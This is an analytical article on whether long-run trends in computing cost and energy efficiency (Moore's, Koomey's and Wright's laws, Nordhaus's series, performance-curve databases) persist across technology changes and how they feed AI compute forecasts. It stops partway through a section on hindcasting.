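# Do hardware efficiency trends survive changes of technology and physical limits?

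## What is measured, and how it enters AI forecasts

Since the 1940s, the energy and money needed for one calculation have fallen roughly exponentially, as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. Moore's law describes the related growth in the number of components on a chip, and Koomey's law describes the growth in calculations per unit of electricity. Many forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) extend these trends by ten or twenty years, because training a modern AI model takes very many calculations and developers can afford more of them as each gets cheaper. The reliability of these forecasts depends on whether the trends continue when one kind of device replaces another, and on how much physical limits allow devices to improve.

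The trends come in several units that look alike and can grow at different speeds.

### Operations and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. "Floating-point" means that the computer stores a number as an integer of limited length times a power of a fixed base, similar to scientific notation (for example, 0.00031 = 31 × 10⁻⁵). FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.

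Conventions for counting operations differ a little. Netlib's *Terms*, a slide from a long-running library of numerical software, counts an addition, multiplication or comparison as one operation, a division or square root as four, and a logarithm as eight. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. These differences hardly matter for AI, because training a neural network consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions.

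The number format, which sets how many bits a chip uses for each number, matters much more. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers counts only 64-bit operations, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Shorter numbers are less precise but take less memory and processing. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the number of operations a chip does per second.

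So a FLOP/s figure is incomplete without its number format, and there is more than one way to compare figures across formats. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI developers on estimating training compute count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Epoch AI, in its data on chip performance per dollar, multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16 bits and twice as many in 8 bits. Switching to 8 bits doubles the compute under the Commission's rule but leaves Epoch AI's figure unchanged. The Commission's count is closer to what a developer gains, provided the model learns about as well with the shorter numbers, while Epoch AI's is closer to the amount of work the chip does.

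### Energy efficiency and cost-performance

Energy efficiency is the number of operations per unit of energy. Since a watt is one joule per second, FLOP/s per watt and FLOP per joule are the same quantity. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator (a chip built or used mainly for neural network arithmetic), reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that efficiency, each operation takes about 0.7 trillionths of a joule. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit, is far lower.

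Older data use computations per kilowatt-hour. In *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (2010), Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford, divided the number of computations a machine does in an hour at full load by the electricity it was measured to use in that hour. He counted the power of the whole computer (minus the screen, for portables) and used benchmarks to put machines of different eras on one scale. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the H100's figure converts to about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per kilowatt-hour. That figure can't simply be added to an old chart, because it covers only the accelerator and a FLOP is not the same as a "computation" on Koomey's scale.

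Cost-performance is the computing an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and it also has two forms, FLOP/s per dollar and FLOP per dollar. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16 bits and cost about $26,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which gives 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Converting this to FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long and how heavily the chip is used. If it runs for four years at 40% of its top speed, it does about 5 × 10²² operations, or 1.9 × 10¹⁸ per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity, servers and a building.

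A chip's price is a poor guide to either figure. In Epoch AI's overview, Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at its release in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, yet it delivers seventeen times the computation per dollar. Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. Epoch AI's data use sale prices for Nvidia's chips, including the profit margin, but something closer to procurement cost for the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI warns that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better by comparison. Performance per dollar therefore reflects market conditions as well as engineering, and a shortage can hold it down while the chips improve. Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. In the same data, performance per dollar grows 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars.

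### Peak, measured and delivered performance

Most published speeds are peak speeds. TOP500 describes the theoretical peak as a "paper computation", found by multiplying the number of additions and multiplications a processor can complete in one clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. An Intel Itanium 2 at 1.5 gigahertz can complete four operations per cycle, so its peak is 6 billion FLOP/s. No program will exceed that rate, and most will fall well short of it.

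A measured speed comes from running a standard program. TOP500 uses Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* exclude shortcuts such as computing in fewer than 64 bits and refining the answer afterwards. LineShine, the Chinese machine that led the November 2026 list, reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, 80% of its peak of 2.736 × 10¹⁸, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews in *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

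Linpack is a regular, predictable job. In real work, processors spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so the delivered speed is lower. Utilisation is the ratio of delivered to peak speed. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, training an image-generating model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training used about 10²³ FLOP.

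If actual performance falls short of peak performance by a constant ratio, both grow at the same rate. If the ratio changes, peak figures misstate the trend. Epoch AI's index of hardware research, *AI chips*, gives a recent example. In one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak figures understated the gain in this case, but they can also overstate it if arithmetic speeds up and memory does not.

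### What Moore's law is about

Moore's law describes the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, not any of these quantities. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, until the growing risk that a defect ruins the whole chip pushes the cost per component up again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it was growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected 65,000 components by 1975.

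Moore's article also makes claims about price and power, either of which could be wrong even if its component count is right. He expected the cost of making one component to fall to a tenth by 1970, and noted that smaller dimensions allow a circuit to run faster at the same power per unit of area.

Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 among three sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that used less of the surface for isolation and wiring and more for working components. Moore thought this source was nearly exhausted, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the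 decade.

Other people then changed what Moore's law measures as well as its rate. Mollick (2006), a management scholar at MIT, describes it as "a number of different laws that have replaced each other in succession" and cites a popular version, found in neither of Moore's two papers, in which chip performance doubles every eighteen months. In Intel's *Press Kit* on the law, the number of transistors doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which adds a claim about cost to the count. But doubling the transistors doesn't necessarily make a program twice as fast or halve its energy use. Koomey warns that trends in transistor counts, benchmark results and the speed of real software all differ.

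### Doubling times

A quantity that grows at a continuous rate *g* is *e*^(*gt*) times its starting value after *t* years. Setting that equal to 2 gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Published rates are mostly yearly percentages, which need converting first: for growth of *r* per year, *g* = ln(1 + *r*). Epoch AI's 49% a year gives *g* = 0.40 and a doubling time of 1.7 years. Someone who puts 0.49 straight into the formula gets 1.4 years.

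A doubling time of 1.57 years means *g* = 0.4415, or growth of about 55% a year and a factor of *e*^4.415 = 82.7 in a decade. With a doubling time of 2.6 years, the factor for a decade is only about 14.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Factor in 10 years | Factor in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 1.57 years | 55.5% | 82.7 | about 6,800 |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 | 1,024 |
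| 2.6 years | 31% | 14.4 | about 207 |
| 5 years | 15% | 4 | 16 |

If each doubling of efficiency takes one year longer, efficiency after a decade is lower than it would otherwise have been by a factor of nearly 6, and after two decades by a factor of 33.

Compounding also makes it risky to extrapolate from short data series. Epoch AI estimated its 49% annual growth rate from three years of chip sales, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over a decade, that interval becomes 22-fold to 159-fold growth. Converting between growth rates and doubling times is also a quick way to check published figures. In its overview, Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips grows by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year means doubling in 2.1 years, and doubling in 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year.

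### What it means for a trend to survive

A change of technology here means replacing the basic switching device, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. A design change is a gain made with the same kind of device, for instance by wiring a chip for one sort of arithmetic or by shortening its number format. Moore's "cleverness" was design change. Shrinking a transistor is not a change of technology either. The move from separately packaged transistors to integrated circuits is a borderline case, because the switch was still a transistor but was made and connected in a completely different way.

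The distinction matters because a performance curve, a time series of cost or performance, can follow either a technology or a function. The curve for vacuum tubes ends when people stop improving vacuum tubes. The curve for calculation, by whatever device, may carry on. When somebody says that a trend "survived" a change of technology, they may mean any of these:

- The function went on improving. Calculation kept getting cheaper after the old device had stalled, at whatever pace.
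- The rate stayed the same. The doubling time after the change matched the doubling time before it.
- There was no gap at the handover. The new device was ready, and good enough, by the time the old one ran out.

Efficiency can keep improving, and even return to its old rate of improvement, yet remain below its original trend. If efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, stalls for five years while engineers get a new device to work, and then resumes its old pace, every later value is about a ninth of what the original trend would have given. If the new technology takes over without a pause but the doubling time lengthens to 2.6 years, there is no visible gap, but the shortfall keeps growing. A five-year pause is barely visible on a chart that covers eighty years and many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but it could be the most important fact for a ten-year forecast. Evidence that efficiency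 kept improving is the easiest kind to find and the least useful to a forecaster.

### Where hardware enters a forecast

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. One can calculate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, without knowing which chips were used. For many language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. In one of the European Commission's examples, 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

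Forecasters usually come from the hardware side, where the Commission's formula is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

for *N* chips that run for *L* seconds at peak speed *H* and utilisation *U*. If each chip draws *p* watts, multiplying and dividing by *p* turns this into (*N* × *p*) × *L* × (*H* × *U* / *p*). In words:

training compute = power × time × FLOP per joule

Doing the same with the cost of one chip for one second gives

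training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Both are true by definition, and they describe the same training run, one by its energy budget and the other by its money budget. For example, 100 megawatts of H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation use 8.6 × 10¹⁴ joules, ignoring cooling and other overheads. Each joule yields 0.4 × 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP, for a total of 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same 100 megawatts powers about 140,000 chips, which cost $3.6 billion at the 2025 price. If the chips last four years, 100 days of use is worth about $250 million of that. At 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, this also gives 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

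Hardware trends enter only through the last factor in each identity. Because the factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. If spending doubles every year (*g* = 0.693) and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.6 years (*g* = 0.267), training compute grows at 0.960 and doubles about every 0.72 years. If hardware stopped improving, compute would still double every year as long as spending did. In practice, though, the factors are not independent. Cheaper computation may attract more spending, and a developer who expects better chips next year may wait.

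Dividing one identity by the other gives the joules used per dollar, which equal FLOP per dollar divided by FLOP per joule. Epoch AI's overview reports that the watts drawn per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because FLOP per dollar and FLOP per joule have improved at about the same rate. At that ratio, spending ten times as much on chips requires about ten times the electricity. If FLOP per dollar grew faster than FLOP per joule, each dollar spent would add more to power demand, and a developer could run out of electricity before running out of money.

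## The record of cost and energy per operation

Most of the evidence on long-run computing trends comes from two series. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) estimated the cost of a calculation from 1850 to 2006. Koomey and three co-authors then estimated how many calculations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour from 1946 to 2009. Koomey's series reuses Nordhaus's figures for computer speed, so the two series don't independently confirm each other, and a mistake in those figures would distort both trends in the same way.

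### One scale from pencils to processors

No single test covers both a clerk adding up a ledger and a processor simulating the weather, because their jobs are so different. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 devices, rated each with a test that suited its time, and converted the ratings to one scale on which hand calculation counts as 1. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty has roughly one unit of computing power.

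Before the Second World War almost all commercial machines only added, so Nordhaus compared them by addition time and assumed that users multiplied by repeated addition. For electronic computers up to about 1975 he relied mainly on an index that also counts memory and the time spent reading data in and printing results out. For recent machines he used SPEC, an industry benchmark made up of real programs such as file compression, chess and weather models. A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec needs so few inputs that it works for almost any device:

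power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication.

To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus counted 10% of each machine's price per year as interest and another 10% as depreciation, spread both over 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. A $10,000 machine therefore costs $1 an hour before electricity and staff. A million hand computations, at one per second, take 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer did the same work for about $6 × 10⁻¹¹.

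Nordhaus puts the total gain in computing at between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the measure. In his main table, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, computation per inflation-adjusted dollar 7 trillion-fold, and computation per hour's wages 73 trillion-fold. The last figure is the largest because wages rose about tenfold relative to other prices.

Small errors could build up when one test is linked to the next. As a check, Nordhaus timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer, which did a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. From these times, Moravec's formula put the Dell at 4.7 × 10¹¹ times the power of a person with a pencil, while the index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹. The two figures differ by 15% after a change of eleven orders of magnitude, which rules out any large drift, at least for plain arithmetic.

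Growth rates over a few years are much less reliable. Nordhaus compared two commercial benchmarks on the same 30 machines from 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one and 38% on the other, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the difference. From 1992 to 2002, one of these benchmarks improved by 52% a year and Nordhaus's index by 62%, a gap that compounds to a factor of 2.7 over the decade.

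### The slow century and the wartime break

Mechanical calculation improved slowly. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as the same clerk with a pencil. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four of five contests. Nordhaus estimates the total gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s at perhaps tenfold.

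He estimates pre-war productivity growth at around 3% a year, about the same as in the rest of the economy. His regression, which fits a line with bends to the logarithm of cost, gives 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a comparison by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, cites a series with faster growth, in which cost-performance rose tenfold about every twenty years before the 1940s.

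The data from before 1940 are poor. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from that period but considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12. Published estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three.

Errors of that size could hide or create a modest pre-war trend, but they can't explain the later fall in cost. The cost of a computation fell by a factor of five between hand calculation and the typical device of 1900–1939, then by a factor of almost 700 billion between that device and the typical computer of 2000–2006. A statistical test for a change in trend puts the break at 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

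In Nordhaus's data, the exponential trend that forecasters extend began at a specific time, with a change of technology. A popular chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead shows one smooth curve through the whole twentieth century. Nordhaus's data don't show which invention caused the break, because relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs all arrived within a few years of each other.

### Sixty years at uneven speed

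From 1945 to 2006, computation per dollar grew by an average of 45% a year, continuously compounded. This is equivalent to annual growth of 57%, or a doubling every 1.54 years. *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft by Nordhaus, gives close to 50% a year for 1940 to 2002. The published 45% figure uses the later data.

The average hides large swings:

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (continuous rate) | Years for cost to halve |
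|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 |

Progress clearly continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers in the late 1950s, but the evidence that it continued at the same rate is weak. The estimated slowdown after 1955 is small, at 2.6 percentage points a year, but its standard error is 10.8. The data are compatible with anything from a speed-up of about 19 points to a slowdown of about 24.

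The slowest post-war decade of progress was 1975 to 1985, when microprocessors were displacing older kinds of transistor computer. Nordhaus could not settle the timing or the cause of the slowdown, so it can't be confidently attributed to that change. Progress was fastest in the following decade, which saw no change of device. Nordhaus notes that all the gains in the last thirty years of his series came from improving one technology, the microprocessor running stored programs.

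These swings can cause large forecasting errors. Someone who in 1985 extended the previous decade's rate to 2006 would have expected the cost of computation to fall about 90-fold, but it fell more than a millionfold. Using the average rate from 1945 to 1985, about 36% a year, would still have underestimated the fall by a factor of roughly 650.

The price of computers fell much more slowly than the price of computation. Adjusted for general inflation, the official US price index for computers and peripherals declined 19% a year from 1969 to 2004, while Nordhaus's series for the price of computation declined 51% a year from 1969 to 2005. Nordhaus attributes the difference to statisticians building the official indexes from the prices of components and features instead of measured performance, and to computers coming to include much that does not compute. In late 2005, a Dell computer that sold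 for $809 contained a processor that sold for $218. Nordhaus estimates that leaving out the extras would raise the decline in his series only from 45% to 48% a year over four decades.

### Measuring computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey and his co-authors had power measurements for 76 computers. They took the speeds of 40 directly from Nordhaus and estimated the speeds of the other 36 by comparing each with a similar machine on his list. A computer with twice the benchmark score of its reference machine, for example, counted as twice as fast. Only six of the 36 had SPEC scores. For those six, using a cruder measure based on technical specifications would have changed the results by −8% to +20%, which is negligible on a scale that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

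Power was harder to determine. The wattage printed on a computer's power supply is usually two to three times what the machine draws, so the team accepted only measurements. For early machines they relied mainly on surveys by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. For recent ones they took some measurements themselves, in several cases opening fifteen browser windows in quick succession to load the processor. Some measurements from around 2001 covered only idle computers, and the team added 20 watts to these. The sources also conflict in places. A 1946 newspaper report gave the power of ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, as 150 kilowatts, and a later army survey gave 174.

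ENIAC did 18.2 computations per second on Koomey's scale, or about 65,500 an hour. It drew 150 kilowatts, so it did 437 computations per kilowatt-hour. A Dell laptop from 2009 did 1.54 × 10¹⁵ per kilowatt-hour, 3.5 trillion times as many. Since log₂(3.5 × 10¹²) is 41.7, efficiency doubled about 42 times in the 63 years between the two machines, or once every 1.51 years.

This calculation depends on the choice of machines. A Dell server from the same year did only 5.2 × 10¹⁴ computations per kilowatt-hour, partly because makers of battery-powered laptops have more reason to save energy. From ENIAC to the server, efficiency doubled 40 times, or once every 1.57 years. That happens to equal the doubling time Koomey obtained by fitting a line through all 76 machines.

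### What 76 machines can show

Koomey also fitted separate lines to shorter periods. In the table, the 95% intervals for growth are converted to doubling times.

| Period | Main technology | Machines | Doubling time (years) | 95% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1958 | Vacuum tubes | 10 | 1.35 | 0.94–2.4 |
| 1958–1963 | Changeover to transistors | 19 | 1.18 | 0.59–463 |
| 1963–1981 | Transistors, then integrated circuits | 5 | 1.55 | 1.1–2.5 |
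| 1981–2009 | Microprocessors | 45 | 1.53 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 1946–2009 | All | 76 | 1.57 | 1.5–1.6 |

Koomey concludes that efficiency grew fastest during the changeover from tubes to transistors and more slowly in the era of separate transistors. The central estimates fit this, but the intervals are too wide to establish it. They range from an 18-fold to a 1,550-fold gain per decade for the tube era, and from a doubling every seven months to practically no growth for the changeover.

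The changeover estimate also depends heavily on one computer. The UNIVAC 1105 of 1958 is the only tube machine among the 19, and it is the earliest and least efficient. Refitting the line to the other 18 lowers the continuous growth rate from 59% to about 45% a year, with a 95% interval from a 21% decline to 110% growth. Most of the apparent speed-up may therefore be a single jump from tubes to transistors rather than a faster pace of improvement.

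The 1963–1981 line is based on a Honeywell mainframe, two small computers from Digital Equipment Corporation, the Cray-1 supercomputer and the IBM PC. The sample has no machines from between 1965 and 1971 or between 1976 and 1981, so progress could have paused for several years in either gap. The line also mixes technical progress with differences between mainframes, supercomputers and home computers. For example, the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer from 1982, was less energy-efficient than the 1976 Cray-1.

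This mixing also explains why the overall doubling time in the table is longer than that of any single period. The periods were fitted separately, so their lines don't have to meet. The line for 1963–1981 ends about three times higher than the line for 1981–2009 begins, because the later sample starts with several inefficient home computers. This drop between the two lines flattens the overall line but neither of the shorter ones.

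The long-run average growth rate is much more certain, because total growth was more than a trillionfold and an error of a few times at either end barely changes the average. But efficiency could still have departed from the trend along the way. The machines typically lie above or below the trend line by a factor of 3.4, equal to nearly three years of growth, so a stall of two or three years at a change of technology would be hard to see.

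A slowdown at the end of the series is also hard to see in the fitted line. The line for 1981–2009 has a doubling time of 1.53 years, but between 2001 and 2009 the efficiency of the median computer in Koomey's table rose only 7.5-fold, a doubling every 2.8 years.

### The handover from tubes to transistors

Vacuum-tube computers improved quickly until transistors replaced them. Heat made tubes fail, so designers had a strong reason to reduce power even when electricity was a minor expense. Smaller tubes and lower currents also made the machines faster. The most efficient tube computer in Koomey's sample, the IBM 704 of 1956, did about 700 times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as ENIAC. The two later tube machines were less efficient, but two machines are too few to show that tube computers had stopped improving.

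A logic gate built from separate transistors used about a tenth of the power of one built from tubes. Whole computers could improve by more than that. IBM's transistorised 7090 of 1959 drew 28 kilowatts, compared with 75 for the tube-based 704, and was ten times as fast, a 28-fold gain in efficiency in three years. At the tube era's average pace, efficiency would have risen less than fivefold in that time.

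Many transistor machines did much worse. The computers in the sample from 1959 to 1961 all used transistors, yet the most efficient did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Koomey attributes this spread to engineers trying out different ways of building with transistors. The sample also ranges from small business computers to the IBM 7030 (Stretch), one of the most powerful machines of its time. The least efficient of the group, IBM's small 1620, did fewer computations per kilowatt-hour than the tube-based 704 had done four years earlier.

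The transition from tubes to transistors left no visible gap, since good transistor computers were on sale within a year of the last tube machine in the sample. We cannot tell from these data whether it changed the rate of improvement. Transistors did not guarantee a better computer, because the design of the machine mattered at least as much as the tenfold saving per gate.

### Cost since 2000

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, shortly after the speed of single processors began to level off. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the cost trend to 2022 using SPEC benchmark scores and the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. The cost levels in the two series are not directly comparable because Nordhaus's covers whole machines rather than chips.

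They too had to link successive versions of a benchmark. One Cisco server, for example, scored 9.86 on a 2017 speed test and 83 on the 2006 version, so they multiplied other 2017 scores by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. SPEC warns that no universal formula converts one version to another, because the ratio varies between machines. The SPEC data also contain more high-end servers than a typical sample of computers would.

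Coyle and Hampton used four tests, covering whole-number and floating-point work. For each kind of work, one test measures how fast a computer finishes a single task and another how many tasks it completes when running several at once. They also analysed graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and have become the main chips for AI, with data from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*. Their tables express growth in powers of ten. A rate that they list as 19.5% a year, for instance, means a cost reduction by a factor of 10^0.195, or 1.57. Converted to the years that cost takes to halve, their results are:

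| Hardware | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs, average of four tests | 1.5 | 3.4 | 21 |
| CPUs, several whole-number tasks at once | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| CPUs and GPUs, weighted by their shares in top supercomputers | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The 21-year figure overstates the slowdown because one test skews the average. On the floating-point test with a single task, the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year after 2015. Without this test, cost halved about every eight years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and scientific computing raised the price of chips that are good at such work, and that shortages after 2020 raised it further.

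GPUs offset part of the slowdown. They use the same kind of transistor as CPUs, so this was a change of design, not technology. How much they helped depends on their share of the world's computing, which nobody had measured. If that share was 1% in 2006 and grew by 10% a year, the cost of all computation took 16 years to halve after 2015; if it grew by 30% a year, the cost took under four years to halve.

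### When did the cost trend slow?

In their abstract, Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, "but not earlier". AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017) implies an earlier date. Between 2011 and 2017, peak performance per dollar among the cheapest GPUs grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century. A separate benchmark gave a rate of tenfold every 12 years. AI Impacts found no sign of slowing within the period, so any slowdown must have happened before it or near its start.

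The sources disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Coyle and Hampton looked for a change in the trend within one dataset. AI Impacts compared a few years of GPU prices with a long trend based mostly on other hardware and other tests, and it acknowledges that this could explain some of the difference. Its long-run figures also depend on the unit. Since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years, while floating-point operations per second per dollar have taken 7.7 years to grow as much. The GPU slowdown looks much milder when compared with the slower trend.

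The two studies also picked different chips. AI Impacts followed the cheapest computation on the market, while Coyle and Hampton's GPU data cover both cheap and expensive models. Some of AI Impacts' sources listed a speed without explaining how it was measured, and many chips had no recorded launch price. AI Impacts warns that it looked hardest for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that made the results look plausible.

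The rest of the disagreement comes from how Coyle and Hampton describe their results. In their main analysis, the rate of CPU progress fell by more than half after 2005, and the change is statistically significant on three of the four tests. But they had chosen 2005 and 2015 in advance as the years in which the trend line could bend. When they let it bend in 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead, the early slowdown nearly disappears. Cost halves every 2.0 years before 2006 and every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2013, does not fall from 2013 to 2017, and halves every 4.7 years after that. The journal version, Hampton's *21st century progress in computing*, dates the slowdown to 2010 instead.

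The date is thus uncertain by up to a decade, but the later rates are closer to each other than the abstracts suggest. AI Impacts' range for 2011–2017 corresponds to a halving of cost every 3.0 to 4.8 years. Coyle and Hampton's main estimate for CPUs in 2005–2015, a halving every 3.4 years, falls within that range, as does their estimate for GPUs after 2015. Both of their estimates are at least twice Nordhaus's post-war average of 1.54 years.

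If cost had kept falling at that post-war average, computation would have become about 20,000 times cheaper between 2000 and 2022. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates that it became between 10 and 1,000 times cheaper on CPUs, depending on the test, and about 100 to 300 times cheaper once GPUs are included. By the combined figure, computation in 2022 cost roughly 70 to 200 times what the old trend predicted, although the industry had not changed its basic device. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for recent AI chips is much closer to the post-war pace, but it is based on only three years of sales.

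## What performance-curve databases show

Nordhaus and Koomey each tracked a single function, computation, so their series can't show whether its steady improvement is unusual or how much error to expect when extending such a trend. Other researchers have collected cost data on dozens of technologies, most of them unrelated to computing, and used it to test forecasts. A few longer series also span changes of device.

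### What the database holds

Béla Nagy and his colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute built the Performance Curve Database from research articles, government reports and market studies. Each series gives the yearly inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used 62 of these series, each 10 to 39 years long. They included every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and gave both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years.

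The mix of technologies therefore reflects what people happened to publish. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. Forty-three are chemicals, and the data for many of these come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only four are electronic hardware: transistors, DRAM (the main memory chips in computers), hard disk drives and laser diodes. None of the 66 series measures the cost of a calculation. The data run from 1929 to 2013, according to Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023), but most series cover only ten or twenty of those years.

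### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage every time the total number ever made doubles. As a formula, Wright's law is

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

where *x* is cumulative production and *B* and *w* are constants. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate *w* at 0.38, so the cost falls by 23% with each doubling. For transistors they estimate 0.85, a fall of 44%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

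Researchers in this field also use "Moore's law" in a generalised sense, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

cost = *B* × *e*^(−*mt*)

These look like rival theories, but the economist Devendra Sahal noticed in 1979 that they often make the same prediction. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x* = *A* × *e*^(*gt*). Then *t* = ln(*x*/*A*) / *g*, and putting this into Moore's law gives

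cost = *B* × (*x*/*A*)^(−*m*/*g*)

which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. For transistors, cost fell at a continuous rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582. The ratio is 0.86, almost the same as the 0.85 that comes from fitting Wright's law directly. Nagy and colleagues found similarly close agreement across their 62 technologies.

The agreement is so good because cumulative production grows smoothly even when annual production doesn't, since one bad year hardly changes the total. For styrene, a raw material for plastics, the growth rate of annual production had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for cumulative production.

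The two laws give different forecasts if production changes pace. If transistor production had grown half as fast, cost would have halved every 2.8 years under Wright's law but still every 1.4 years under Moore's. A boom in purchases of AI chips would speed up the fall in their cost only under Wright's law. Historical data rarely show which law is right, because production seldom departs from its exponential trend for long. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production doesn't establish which causes which, since a falling price also raises sales.

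### Forecasting the past

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data available up to a past year, forecast costs for later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of years in every series.

| Formula | What determines cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the year before |
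| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Goddard's formula attributes falling cost to economies of scale, while Wright's attributes it to accumulated experience. The last two formulas combine simpler ones. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data, which suggests that its extra flexibility had captured noise. The team therefore dropped it.

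Comparing the other five required a model of how errors grow. The team measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. The square root of its size grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

√|error| = *a* + *b* × years ahead

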